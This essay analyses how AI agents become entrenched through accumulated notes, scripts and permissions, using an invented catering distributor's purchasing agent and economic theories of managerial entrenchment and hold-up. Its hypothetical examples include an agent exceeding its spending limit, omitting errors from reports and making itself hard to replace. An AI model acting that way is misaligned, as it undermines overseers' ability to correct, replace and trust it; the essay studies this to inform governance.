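# Entrenchment of AI Agents through Organization-Specific Knowledge and Investments

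## What does it mean for an AI agent to be entrenched in an organization?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, memory, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks over many steps. Organizations have begun to give such agents ongoing jobs, in which the agents accumulate records, scripts and connections that a replacement would lack. An agent is entrenched when the organization keeps it, allows it more freedom, or pays more for it because replacing it would be costly. Economists developed this idea for human managers, and a related one for suppliers. It is unsettled how far either idea applies to AI agents.

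For example, a mid-sized distributor of catering supplies might have handed its purchasing to an AI agent eighteen months ago. The agent watches stock levels, asks suppliers for quotes, drafts orders and places the smaller ones itself. It has filled several hundred pages with notes on supplier quirks, such as one firm quoting by the case but invoicing by the pallet, and another delivering late before every public holiday. It has written about forty scripts that clean up price lists and match invoices to deliveries, and nobody on the staff has read them closely. It holds logins for the warehouse system, the ledger and the suppliers' portals. The two buyers who used to do the work have moved to sales.

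The distributor is invented, but the parts of the example exist. EconoTimes' *GrubMarket Adds AI Agent to Draft Food Distributors' Purchase Orders* (2026) describes an agent that prepares orders from supplier documents and leaves staff to review each draft. Other agents already negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), and companies are still working out how much authority to give them. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement of Frontier, a platform for running agents inside companies, that its "AI coworkers" turn past interactions into memories that improve their later work, and that each has its own identity and permissions.

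The distributor is the *principal*, the organization on whose behalf the agent acts. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that the economic theory of agency and the common law of agency both stress how vulnerable a principal is to the agent it relies on. The purchasing agent is the *incumbent*. Its *successor* is the best available agent or person that could take over the work, which might be a rival product or one of the two former buyers.

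Suppose the incumbent's work is worth $40,000 a month to the distributor, and a successor starting tomorrow would do work worth $25,000 a month. The *replacement gap*, the difference in value between the two agents' work given everything already built, is then $15,000 a month. If the gap closes evenly over six months, the distributor forgoes $45,000 while the successor learns. Rewriting scripts, renewing connections and testing the successor on old orders might cost another $35,000. The *switching cost*, everything the organization pays or loses in the changeover, is then $80,000. Unlike the replacement gap, which compares the two agents at one moment, the switching cost is a total, and the $35,000 would remain even if the successor equalled the incumbent from the first hour.

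The two parts of the $80,000 may not last equally long. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that where lock-in consists only of migration labour, such as matching database fields or testing connections, AI will do that labour cheaply and the lock-in will disappear. Lock-in will last, it argues, where the customer cannot export context or counterparties refuse to move. If so, most of the $35,000 will disappear, and the $45,000 will depend on how much of the eighteen months' experience can be transferred.

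People cannot easily pass on much of what they know about their work. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that shows in performance but that nobody has written down, or readily could. The former buyers had it if they could tell from a sales rep's manner that a price rise was coming. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people "know more than we can tell", and contrast it with the near-instant passage of information between artificial agents. The purchasing agent's notes are text and can be copied in seconds. But a line that reads "usual check on pallets" may be enough for the model that wrote it and useless to another, and the forty scripts reflect choices whose reasons were not recorded. Experiments, rather than the analogy with people, are needed to determine whether this amounts to tacit knowledge.

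### What exactly the organization replaces

"Replacing the agent" can mean several things, because an agent has parts that can be replaced separately. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the definition current among developers, that an agent is a model plus a harness. The model takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing between calls. The *harness* is the software around the model, which supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions. *Agent memory*, in this case the several hundred pages of notes, is stored outside the model, and the harness retrieves the relevant lines for the model when a task needs them. The *provider* is the company that supplies the model or the whole service.

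| What the distributor changes | What it keeps | Where trouble is likely |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for a newer version from the same provider | Harness, notes, scripts, logins, supplier contract | Old instructions may produce new behaviour |
| The model, for one from a different provider | Harness, notes, scripts, logins | Instructions tuned to the old model; some harnesses accept only one provider's models |
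| The whole agent | Its own systems, its suppliers, and whatever files it can export | Everything that lived in the old harness |

Even upgrading to a newer version from the same provider may change how an agent behaves. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, cautions in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier* that models from one provider may interpret the same prompt differently. He imagines a pricing agent that cuts a price and sells 10,000 units before anyone notices. The distributor could have a similar accident if the new model treated "three weeks' stock" as a minimum when the old one had treated it as a target.

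Switching to another provider's model depends first on whether the harness allows it. Hugging Face notes that two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, are tightly coupled to their own providers' models, while Antigravity CLI and Hermes Agent let users plug in any model. Even a harness that accepts any model will contain material fitted to the old one. Kimberly Bloomston, product and technology chief at the sales-software company 6sense, told IT Brew that the hardest things to move are models with extra training for one use, numerical indexes for searching documents, prompts adjusted to one model's quirks, and the record of past evaluations. Her company keeps all of these to a minimum.

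An organization that switches to a whole new agent may not even have an inventory of what it is leaving behind. "We're just not even sure what we need to migrate," Kjell Carlsson of the research firm Gartner told the same outlet. Some of what it leaves behind is outside the agent. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026), writing about software development, identifies the processes an organization has adapted to its AI tools and the skills its staff have acquired in using them as sources of switching costs. At the distributor, warehouse staff have learned to phrase requests in the way the agent handles best, and they would have to learn again with a new one.

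The level also matters because replacing a part fixes only the faults in that part, so a firm may be able to change models in an afternoon and still be unable to get rid of the problem. Suppose the purchasing agent has stopped asking for second quotes and sends most orders for paper goods to one supplier. If the habit comes from a line in the notes, a new model will read the same line and probably do the same. If it comes from one of the scripts, it will persist even if the distributor changes the model and clears out the notes. And if the distributor's complaint is about the bill, switching to a newer version from the same provider gives it no bargaining power.

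### Useful or entrenched

Organizations mostly keep agents because the agents do good work, which is fine. Two distributors might renew their purchasing agents for different reasons. The first firm's agent is the best available, and any rival would still buy worse after six months with the notes and scripts. At the second firm, a rival would match the agent by the sixth month and then do better by $2,000 a month. But switching would cost $80,000, which would take another forty months to recover, so the firm keeps its agent. The two renewals look identical from outside, and both managers would truthfully say that they could not easily do without the agent.

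The two distributors differ in what they would do if the successor came with the necessary company-specific knowledge and setup at no cost. The first would keep its incumbent and the second would switch, but nobody can observe this choice because the situation is hypothetical.

Hong and Rezende (2011), in *Lock-In and Unobserved Preferences in Server Operating Systems*, studied this problem in an older technology, asking why firms kept running Windows on their servers when alternatives such as Linux existed. The firms may have been locked in by the cost of retraining staff and upgrading hardware, or they may have thought Windows was better. The two explanations have opposite implications for customers' welfare. Using Windows in one period strongly predicts using it in the next, but either lock-in or a steady preference for Windows could produce that pattern. Hong and Rezende therefore assumed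 that firms with the same history of choices share an unobserved preference, which may shift as they gain experience, and estimated how much dependence on the previous choice remained after accounting for it. Their estimate of lock-in was considerably smaller than the estimates from conventional methods. They do not claim that lock-in was absent, and they do not generalize beyond their sample. Still, their result suggests that long use of a product is not enough to show that an organization depends on it.

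They also concede that a firm may keep a system without ever deciding to. This possibility deserves more weight for AI agents than it usually gets. The distributor's buyers have moved to sales, so it may renew because it is no longer anyone's job to ask whether it should. A calendar reminder to review the renewal would fix this kind of inattention.

The same investment can also make an agent both useful and entrenched. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who entrench themselves by becoming both valuable to shareholders and costly to replace. One of its examples is a secretary who designs a filing system that anyone else would struggle to figure out. The secretary is using the employer's resources to become irreplaceable. This is *agent-specific investment*, which means spending the organization's resources on things worth more under the incumbent than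 under a successor. The purchasing agent's notes are such an investment if only its own model can use them well, but they also save the distributor money every week, and no one need have intended them to make the agent harder to replace. The organization might choose the agent again today because it is useful, but if the agent is entrenched, the organization would keep it even if it would not choose it again.

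### Who could gain

Two parties stand to benefit from a high switching cost, and they would benefit in different currencies.

The agent could gain latitude, meaning a wider range of conduct that the principal will tolerate. At the distributor, this might be skipping second quotes, placing an order above its limit and reporting it afterwards, or leaving an error out of the weekly summary. Latitude implies nothing about what the agent wants, and Shleifer and Vishny likewise leave open what managers ultimately want. Latitude matters because instructions are incomplete. Hadfield and Koh compare the specification of an AI system's goals to a contract that cannot cover every case, so its designers cannot be sure what it is optimizing. In cases the instructions don't cover, the principal falls back on its power to remove an agent whose conduct it dislikes. The prospect of dismissal also deters a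 human manager, but it is safer not to assume that it deters an AI agent. The principal is then left with removal itself, which the switching cost makes expensive.

The provider could gain by raising its price. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains that switching costs give a seller market power over a customer after the first sale, and that sellers compete beforehand for that power, often with introductory bargains. The provider could double its fee even if the purchasing agent behaves scrupulously. The provider also does not depend on the survival of any particular agent, since it can end the incumbent by withdrawing a model version and still keep the revenue by moving its customers to the next one.

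The two gains therefore need different evidence. To show that a provider has gained, one would compare what dependent customers pay with what customers who can easily leave pay for the same service, or track how prices change as dependence grows. Latitude, such as tolerance of skipped quotes, is harder to prove, and a steep price rise is not evidence of it. One would have to show that the organization knew about the conduct, would have replaced an agent that was easy to replace over it, and kept this one because it was harder to replace.

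### The question

Can switching costs grow until the organization tolerates conduct for which it would otherwise replace the agent?

If the distributor plans two years ahead, a switching cost of $80,000 comes to about $3,300 a month, and keeping a misbehaving agent is cheaper than replacing it as long as the misconduct costs less than that. A shorter horizon makes matters worse. A firm that expects to overhaul all its systems in a year has only twelve months to recover the switching cost, so the tolerable damage doubles to nearly $6,700 a month.

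A lax principal tolerates bad conduct even when the agent is easy to replace, so tolerance alone does not show that an agent is entrenched. Instead of replacing the agent, the distributor can also rewrite its instructions, delete the offending note or withdraw its permission to place orders, none of which has a close equivalent with a human manager's habits. How much bad conduct the distributor will tolerate therefore depends on the easiest remedy that works, and correcting an agent requires someone who understands purchasing well enough to see what has gone wrong.

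The $80,000 switching cost is also a figure for month eighteen, and it could rise or fall after that. By month sixty the notes will be longer, the scripts will depend on one another, and the former buyers may have left the company, all of which would raise the cost. But successor agents will probably be better at reading what others wrote, which would make migration cheaper.

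## How do managers make themselves costly to replace?

Managers can make themselves costly to replace by spending the firm's money on things that they run better than anyone else would. In Shleifer and Vishny's example, the chief executive of a railroad can spend a large amount of spare cash on upgrading the line or pay it out as dividends. If she is the best available person to run a railroad, she has a reason to upgrade even when dividends would make the shareholders richer, because a bigger railroad would lose more by replacing her. Earlier work on hold-up, the subject of the next section, concluded that people invest too little in a relationship that leaves them exposed, whereas managers invest too much because they are spending the shareholders' money.

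### The model

Let I be the amount the incumbent invests in a business she is good at, and let B(I) be the profit this brings per unit of managerial ability, before subtracting the investment's cost. B rises with I, but each additional unit adds less than the one before. If the incumbent's ability is *a* and each unit of investment costs *p*, the firm is worth *a* × B(I) − *p* × I before it pays her. A successor of lower ability *b* would take over the same assets, and the firm would be worth *b* × B(I) − *p* × I under him. The investment cost is the same in both cases, so the replacement gap, which is the difference between the two values, is (*a* − *b*) × B(I). This gap widens with every unit she invests, including units that cost more than they bring in.

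The successor must also be unable to undo the investment. Hiring staff doesn't entrench a manager, because a successor can fire the new employees. But a specialized plant entrenches a manager who is good at running it, if the firm could sell it only at a heavy loss. Shleifer and Vishny assume for simplicity that the resale price is zero.

The manager negotiates her pay with the board after the investment's cost is sunk, so the board considers only who would run the existing assets best. Her pay therefore rises with the gap between the assets' value under her and their value under the best replacement, though by less than a dollar for each dollar. "Pay" here includes the company aircraft and any pet project that the board allows despite knowing it is wasteful. The board could have stopped the investment earlier, but it may have known too little to judge it or may have agreed with the strategy.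 Even several years later, it is hard to tell whether a manager overpaid by 10 percent for a growing company.

Boards also differ in how much underperformance they accept, which Shleifer and Vishny denote by C. A board fires the incumbent manager only if it expects the firm to earn over C more under a successor. C is close to zero for a vigilant board, but they think it is very high for many boards. Managers can raise C, for instance by influencing who sits on the board, but their model does not include this.

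Suppose, for example, that B(I) is 2√I, the incumbent's ability is 10, the successor's is 8, the unit cost is 1 and C is zero. The incumbent owns a fifth of the shares, and her pay is half the gap. The firm's value before pay is 20√I − I, which is highest at an investment of 100. But the manager maximizes her pay plus a fifth of the firm's value after pay. This sum equals 5.6√I − 0.2I, which is highest when √I is 14, so she invests 196.

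| | Best for firm value | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 100 | 196 |
| Firm value under the incumbent, before pay | 100 | 84 |
| Firm value under the successor, before pay | 60 | 28 |
| Replacement gap | 40 | 56 |
| Incumbent's pay | 20 | 28 |
| Firm value after the incumbent's pay | 80 | 56 |

Counting her shares, the manager ends up with 39.2 instead of 36. The other shareholders end up with 44.8 instead of 64, so her gain of 3.2 costs them 19.2. Shleifer and Vishny stress that although executive pay may be small relative to the firm's value, the investments managers make to protect that pay can waste enormous sums.

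Most of the gap would exist without overinvestment. The gap is already 40 at the value-maximizing investment of 100, and overinvestment adds only 16. The fact that an incumbent is costly to replace is therefore not, by itself, evidence of misconduct.

### Contracts that depend on one person

The previous section's secretary, with her private filing system, does not fit these equations very well. Her system makes everyone else's work worse without necessarily improving her own. Shleifer and Vishny group her with a plant manager who hides details of operations from headquarters, or who is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish.

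*Synergies and Internal Agency Conflicts* (Fulghieri and Hodrick, 2006) models this kind of sabotage by a manager who fears the firm will sell her division. Suppose the division is worth 50 to the firm and 55 to a buyer, and the manager can, at some trouble to herself, lower its value to the buyer to 45. The firm then keeps the division. If it were worth 60 to the firm, the board would keep it without her obstruction, and if it were worth 40, the board would sell it even at the lowered value. She therefore gains from obstruction only when selling is slightly better than keeping the division. By the same reasoning, an organization should worry most about opaque records when its incumbent has just begun to fall behind the alternatives.

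Promises can also entrench a manager. A firm has many *implicit contracts*, which are unwritten promises that no court would enforce, such as a promotion promised to a good engineer. If the engineer trusts the manager but not the company, he may leave when she does. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of the director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, one of the highest-paid chief executives in the United States, ceased to run it. A manager who wants to be irreplaceable therefore has a reason to leave promises unwritten even when she could easily write them down.

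### What happens when an executive dies suddenly

Shleifer and Vishny use implicit contracts to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies, even though the shareholders would have been wrong to fire him. They suggest that if he dies, the firm inherits many of his contracts and stops paying him, whereas if the board fires him, he takes the contracts with him.

*An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) examined 53 such deaths. Share prices barely moved on average, but the changes varied more than usual, so investors regretted some deaths and welcomed others. Sudden deaths are useful to economists because boards don't choose them, whereas a dismissal usually comes with other problems.

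*Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026) examines a larger sample of 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. In the four trading days around the announcement, a tenth of the companies lost at least 13 percent of their value and another tenth gained at least 11 percent. When the executive was over 62, the share price rose by an average of 3.7 percent if he had served for more than 14 years but fell by an average of 0.5 percent if he had served for less time, so age alone does not explain the gains. Jenter and colleagues suggest that many older executives lower the value of their firms, and that boards manage to remove the ones who have not had time to become entrenched.

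Other samples show similar results. Salas (2010), in *Entrenchment, governance, and the stock price reaction to sudden executive deaths*, found that share prices rose 6.8 percent when the executive who died had served more than ten years and the shares had done badly over the previous three. Byrka-Kita, Czerwinski and Gola found that investors on the Warsaw exchange reacted negatively to the deaths of key people in general but positively to the loss of an entrenched chief executive.

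These studies support the idea of entrenchment better than they support the 1989 model. In the worked example, the firm is worth 56 to shareholders after the incumbent's pay. If she died, it would be worth 28 under her successor, before his pay. The share price would therefore fall, even though she wasted investors' money, because that money is already spent and she manages the resulting investment better than he would. For the price to rise on her death, either the board must have been lenient enough to keep someone worse than the successor, or the firm must keep the contracts she made without having to pay her. Jenter and colleagues find that changes in pay explain little of the price movements, which counts against the second explanation, at least for salaries, but their pay data would not capture the cost of a pet project.

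How much managers overinvest, and so how much the model matters in practice, depends on the share of the gap they can claim, which economists have not settled. Nguyen and Nielsen (2014), in *What death can tell*, compared share-price reactions to the sudden deaths of 149 executives with those executives' pay, and estimated that a chief executive keeps about 65 percent of the marginal surplus from the relationship. Using that figure instead of one half in the worked example raises the manager's investment to 231 and lowers the firm's value to 73. But they also report that Gabaix and Landier, using a different method, arrived at 2 percent. With that figure, the manager would invest 103 and the firm would lose almost no value.

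### Other tests, and a rival explanation

Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers overpay for acquisitions that make them harder to replace, and that a firm should gain when it sells a division to someone who can run it better. Studies they cite found that bidders, especially poorly performing ones, often lose market value when they announce a takeover. Others found that some oil exploration was wasteful and that managers who owned few shares resisted takeovers.

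Later evidence is mixed. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) found that chief executives invest more and divest less as their tenure lengthens, and that the quality of the investment falls. It attributes this to conflicts of interest between managers and owners. But Shleifer and Vishny also predicted that managers would favour the businesses they know, and *Empire-Building or Bridge-Building?* (Xuan, 2009) found that new chief executives give significantly more capital to divisions other than the ones they came from, especially when their authority is weak. This could still fit the theory if new chief executives need allies first and entrench themselves later, but that is a guess.

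Nearly all of this evidence also fits a simpler explanation: managers may build empires because they enjoy running them, rather than to make themselves hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny reply that power takes effort to acquire, and that a chief executive cannot do as she likes just by holding the office. But they admit that the rival view would be "extremely difficult to reject", because it amounts to saying that managers like whatever they do. The same difficulty arises with an AI agent that writes four hundred pages of notes, since it may simply have been instructed to keep notes.

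### From managers to AI agents

The catering distributor's purchasing agent has a counterpart for each term in the model, but some of the counterparts are poor.

| In the model | At the distributor | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Notes, scripts and connections | Notes and scripts cost very little to produce |
| Ability | How much good work a model gets out of the notes and scripts | A copy of the incumbent has the same ability |
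| Irreversibility | Nobody would buy forty used scripts | A good successor might rewrite them in a day |
| Pay | Latitude, such as skipped quotes | Latitude can cost the distributor money without benefiting the agent |
| Ownership share | None | The agent bears no part of the waste |
| Leniency, C | The loss the distributor accepts before it acts | With the buyers gone, nobody may be able to estimate the loss |

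The most serious problem with applying the model to AI agents concerns pay. Shleifer and Vishny assume that a dollar of pay costs the shareholders a dollar and is worth a dollar to the manager. An agent draws no salary, and if it skips a second quote and the distributor overpays by $500, there may be no one on the agent's side who is $500 better off. The model's account of the board still applies, since a wide gap makes any principal tolerate more. But in its account of the manager, she widens the gap because she gains from it, so that part applies only to an agent whose behaviour responds to such a gain. A later section considers whether entrenchment can arise without that gain.

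Employers also give people latitude for reasons that have little to do with how hard they are to replace. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) shows in a formal model that an employer may let a human decide, even where an AI's choice would be better aligned, because people put more effort into learning about decisions that are theirs to make. An AI agent needs no such encouragement, so the distributor cannot justify letting its agent exceed the spending limit as a way to motivate it.

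An agent's lack of shares matters if it does act to widen the gap. In the 1989 equations, only the manager's own shares restrain her. With half the shares instead of a fifth, she would invest 121. With none, her payoff would be her pay alone, and she would never stop investing. Shleifer and Vishny say that in practice a board or a hostile bidder would eventually stop her. The distributor's agent has no shares, so the distributor has to provide all the restraint.

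A second copy of the same model, given the same notes and scripts, has a replacement gap of zero, so the distributor need not fear a breakdown or a resignation. Copying doesn't help if the distributor objects to the model's conduct, because the copy will behave in the same way. An agent is also easier to dismiss than a manager, who leaves with her contacts and the promises people made to her, because the agent takes nothing with it. If the notes record that a supplier holds back stock because of an informal Friday call, and the distributor controls the notes, the agent's successor can keep making the call.

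### What economists of agency can say about AI

Researchers applied the economics of agents and principals to AI before anyone had AI purchasing agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposed using the theory of incomplete contracts as a framework for aligning AI systems with human aims. The economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent economics to question a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in which AI systems gradually acquire influence at people's expense. Hanson argued that this would require enormous *agency rents*, which are what an agent gains because its interests differ from its principal's and the principal cannot watch everything. In his view, anyone who expects AI to differ radically from the agency problems economists have already studied has the burden of arguing for that.

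Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, checked whether the economics supports Hanson and concluded that it settles little either way. A small change of assumptions can reverse a model's result, and the models nearly always assume enforceable contracts. After searching at length and consulting specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Hanson replied that people can complain about fragile assumptions in any theory, so the complaint does not count specially against this one. That is fair as a general point, but it still leaves few models of less capable principals, and a distributor whose buyers have left is such a principal, because it understands the work less well than its agent does.

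They do suggest a substitute for the missing wage. An AI system needs computing power to run, so its rent might be extra computing power that it uses for its own purposes. They add that an agent could hardly save up such gains if its owner switched it off after each task. The distributor would see this rent as a larger bill from the provider.

Carlier and Davidson expect copying to limit rents, because a firm can multiply AI agents far more easily than trained workers, and the agents would then compete. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why poor monitoring would leave competing agents any rent at all. Carlier and Davidson conceded that they had overstated their case, and changed their claim from agents that *will* extract rents to agents that *could*. The 1989 model supplies an answer. Agents can compete fiercely when the distributor is hiring, because none of them has any notes yet. Eighteen months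 later only the hired agent has the notes, so it faces no competition until a rival can use them equally well.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection to Hanson in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* He argued that human agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it, so the modest rents that economists find depend on institutions that catch and punish betrayal. Carlier and Davidson think this worry is limited, because people who could not enforce their terms on AI agents would soon notice and stop using them. But entrenchment makes stopping expensive. The distributor might notice in month nineteen and still have to pay $80,000 to stop using its agent.

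### Three remedies

Boards often cannot tell a good investment from an entrenching one, so Shleifer and Vishny expect firms to rely on blunt rules, such as rationing capital. Head offices commonly give each division a fixed budget and require its investments to return more than the cost of capital. These limits slow a manager's investments until her results are visible, but they also block some good projects. Rationing for the purchasing agent would mean limiting the length of its notes, the number of its scripts and the systems it may connect to, and requiring a person to approve any increase.

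The limit should probably be tighter than the one that maximizes firm value before pay. In the worked example, that value is highest with a cap of 100. But the shareholders keep only what is left after pay, which is highest with a cap of 81 because a smaller investment also weakens the manager's bargaining position. A distributor should likewise refuse a script that saves a little money but makes the agent much harder to replace.

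The board can also choose a manager whose own ambitions lead to the investments that shareholders want. With AI agents, it may matter more to choose an incumbent that has close rivals. If the successor's ability in the example were 9.5 instead of 8, the manager would invest 121, her pay would drop from 28 to 5.5, and the firm would be worth 99. The distributor could try to keep rivals close by preferring an agent that writes notes other models can follow, even if another agent is slightly better at buying.

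Finally, a board can offer job protection or generous severance, so that a manager has less to gain from making herself indispensable. Of the remedies, this one applies least well to AI agents. Severance pay has no value to the purchasing agent, and guaranteeing its position would give it the security that the distributor wants to limit. But the agent's provider loses money when a customer leaves, so the distributor could agree to pay it a fee for help with leaving, set in the contract before the agent starts keeping notes.

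## Who gains bargaining power when switching is costly?

The side that would lose less from ending the relationship gains bargaining power. After eighteen months of notes and scripts, that side is probably the provider. *Hold-up* means demanding better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. The provider can do this by raising its fee once the distributor has spent the money, even if it had no influence over the spending.

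### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with a man who installs a printing press and prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs him $1,500 a day and paying for it costs $4,000, so he just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500 at most. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner's best option is to accept, which leaves him losing nearly $2,000 a day.

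The $2,000 is a *quasi-rent*, the part of an asset's return that its owner would lose in its next best use, and that a partner can therefore try to capture. The press owner now has $4,000 a day left after running costs. Without the second publisher, his next best option would be to move the press, which would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day, so the quasi-rent would be $3,000. *Asset specificity* is how much value an asset loses when it moves from its present use or partner to the next best one. Dozens of press owners may have competed for the publisher's business at the start, but that competition does not protect the winner's quasi-rent from the publisher.

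The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper cannot skip a week, so the owner might invent breakdowns or high maintenance bills, which the publisher would struggle to disprove in court. Klein and colleagues observe that newspapers generally own their presses, whereas book publishers, who can wait and use a press anywhere in the country, generally do not. In the week before a public holiday, the distributor is in a similar position to the newspaper because its customers need stock immediately.

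A contract gives only partial protection because nobody can list every contingency in advance. The distributor and the provider can agree on a price per order, but defining good judgement about suppliers would be much harder. Enforcement is also slow. Nearly three years after Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, the lawsuits were still unresolved, and the customers who had settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised.

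The economist Oliver Williamson, who did much of the early work on this problem, described opportunism as "self-interest seeking with guile". Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, considers this misleading because a hold-up can occur without deceit. It requires only an event that the contract does not cover and a gain that outweighs the damage to the opportunist's reputation. An AI provider could therefore hold up its customers without having planned to.

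Williamson also distinguished several kinds of asset specificity, and some fit the distributor well. The warehouse staff's skill in phrasing requests for one agent is a specific human asset. The distributor's need for orders before a holiday is temporal specificity, since the same orders would be worth far less a week later.

### Too little investment or too much

Klein and colleagues expect people who fear hold-up to make fewer specific investments. Suppose the distributor could spend $60,000 reorganizing its product catalogue for the agent, and this would save $100,000 over two years, but only with this provider. Theoretical models often assume the two sides split the quasi-rent equally. If the provider can raise its fee enough to take half the saving, the distributor would get back only $50,000 of its $60,000, so it turns down a project that would have created $40,000 of value. 6sense's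 policy of keeping model-specific material to a minimum may be an example of this caution.

Shleifer and Vishny's manager, who spends the shareholders' money, makes the opposite mistake and invests too much. The distributor could make both mistakes. Its finance director, who would have to pay the higher fee, may approve too few custom integrations, while the agent writes five new scripts a week without asking for approval. The firm would then underinvest in projects that need approval and overinvest in the rest.

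### What leaving would cost the distributor

Suppose the distributor has grown, and its agent now does work worth $100,000 a month. The best successor's work would be worth 40 percent less at first, so the distributor would lose $40,000 in the first month. Rebuilding the scripts and connections would cost another $120,000. For simplicity, the calculation counts a dollar lost next year the same as a dollar lost today.

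If the successor's shortfall halves every month, the losses are $40,000, $20,000, $10,000 and so on, for a total of $80,000. In general, if a fraction *r* of the shortfall remains after each month, the total is $40,000 / (1 − *r*). If the shortfall takes six months to halve, *r* is about 0.891 and the total is about $367,000.

| How the shortfall closes | Lost output | Switching cost, including rebuilding | Per month over a two-year contract |
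|---|---|---|---|
| It halves every month | $80,000 | $200,000 | $8,300 |
| It halves every six months | $367,000 | $487,000 | $20,300 |
| It never closes | $960,000 in two years | $1,080,000 in two years | $45,000 |

In the six-month case, about $23,000 of the lost output comes after the two-year contract ends, so a firm that counted only losses during the contract would get a slightly lower total.

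The last column shows the largest monthly fee increase the provider could impose before leaving became cheaper for the distributor, assuming the successor charges the old fee. Damage from the agent's conduct counts towards the same limit. If the successor learns quickly and the provider has already raised the fee by $6,000 a month, the distributor will tolerate only another $2,300 a month in damage from skipped quotes and other misconduct. Raising the fee therefore reduces how much misconduct the agent can get away with.

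If the shortfall never closes, the switching cost grows by $40,000 every month that the distributor needs the work, so it has no upper limit until the distributor chooses a planning horizon. The provider can charge more whether the successor is worse at buying or cannot learn what the incumbent's notes refer to, but better records would help only in the second case.

Other ways of getting the work done limit how much the distributor can lose each month. If experienced buyers could match the incumbent for $25,000 a month more than its fee, the distributor could limit its loss to $25,000 in a month when it would otherwise lose $40,000. If it had no alternative, it could stop the work and lose the full $100,000 a month, minus the fee it no longer paid.

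Running both agents in parallel may be cheaper. The incumbent keeps placing orders while the successor drafts orders that nobody sends. During this period, the distributor pays the successor's fee, say $8,000 a month, instead of bearing the shortfall. If the shortfall takes six months to halve, the distributor should run both agents for fourteen months and then switch, which lowers the switching cost from $487,000 to about $305,000. This works only if the successor learns as quickly from drafts as from real orders. It also keeps the incumbent in place for over a year, so it helps little if the distributor wants to stop the incumbent's misconduct or if the provider threatens to cut off the service.

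### Who decides what the contract leaves out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as holding the *residual rights of control* over an asset, which are the rights to make every decision about it that the owner has not signed away. If a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract with the printer does not mention, the owner of the press decides. The two sides will probably agree on the extra run if it is worthwhile, but a printer who owns the press can demand more for it. Ownership therefore encourages the owner to invest in the relationship beforehand and discourages the other side from doing so.

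"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" applies its theory to American insurance, in which either the insurer or the sales agent may own the list of clients. An agent who owns the list can take clients to another insurer. Ownership therefore matters most when renewals depend on work by the agent that the insurer cannot easily verify, such as helping with a claim. Property and casualty policies, which cover homes, cars and businesses, generally come up for renewal more often than life insurance. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of property and casualty premiums, but only about 12 percent of life insurance premiums.

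The same reasoning suggests that the distributor should own the purchasing agent's notes. The notes improve when the distributor's staff correct them, and staff have less reason to do so if the provider can charge the distributor for using the corrected notes. The provider also needs an incentive to build good memory software, but that incentive hardly depends on owning one distributor's notes, because it sells the software to many customers.

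The distributor might also pay for an *adapter*, a small set of *weights* (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) added to a general model. Training the adapter on past orders could fit the model to the distributor's work.

| Asset | What its owner can decide | What ownership does not secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Whether a rival's model may read the notes | That the rival's model will understand them |
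| Tool code | Whether to copy the scripts into a new harness | Functions that exist only in the old harness |
| Evaluation records | Whether to test a successor on past cases | Enough people to judge the successor's answers |
| Adapter | Whether to keep, retrain or delete it | Access to the model underneath |

Evaluation records, which show how well the agent handled past cases, may be the most valuable of these in a negotiation. A distributor that can test a replacement agent on last year's orders can estimate whether leaving would cost $200,000 or $487,000. If only the provider has the records, the distributor may accept a fee increase because it overestimates the cost of leaving.

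Grossman and Hart virtually equate ownership with control, so a distributor that has legal title to its notes but cannot export them does not own them in their sense. Owning an asset also does not help if only one person can use it. In their example, a client who buys a law firm with a single lawyer may be no better able than before to get a special service from that lawyer.

An adapter presents the same difficulty, because it works only with the model it was trained for. Klein and colleagues describe a similar case at the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freeze. Franchisees had to buy all their equipment except a patented feeder, which they had to rent for a dollar a month. Without the feeder, the other equipment had little resale value. Klein and colleagues think this arrangement discouraged franchisees from neglecting quality, but note that it also exposed them to an opportunistic franchisor. A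 distributor that pays for an adapter to a model it can only rent is similarly exposed to the model's provider. It could avoid this risk by using an open-weight model, which, as Hadfield and Koh explain, customers can download and modify on their own computers.

Another view is that most of the specific investment will lie outside the agent. Tassilo Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, apply Williamson's argument to *systems of record*, the databases that hold a firm's official orders and accounts. They expect agents to become interchangeable if each needs only one connection, to a shared protocol, rather than a separate one to every other component. Both founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market, and they acknowledge that the prediction fails if the protocols become proprietary and their owners control access. Even if they are right about connections, a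 new model using a shared protocol would still need to learn what "usual check on pallets" means.

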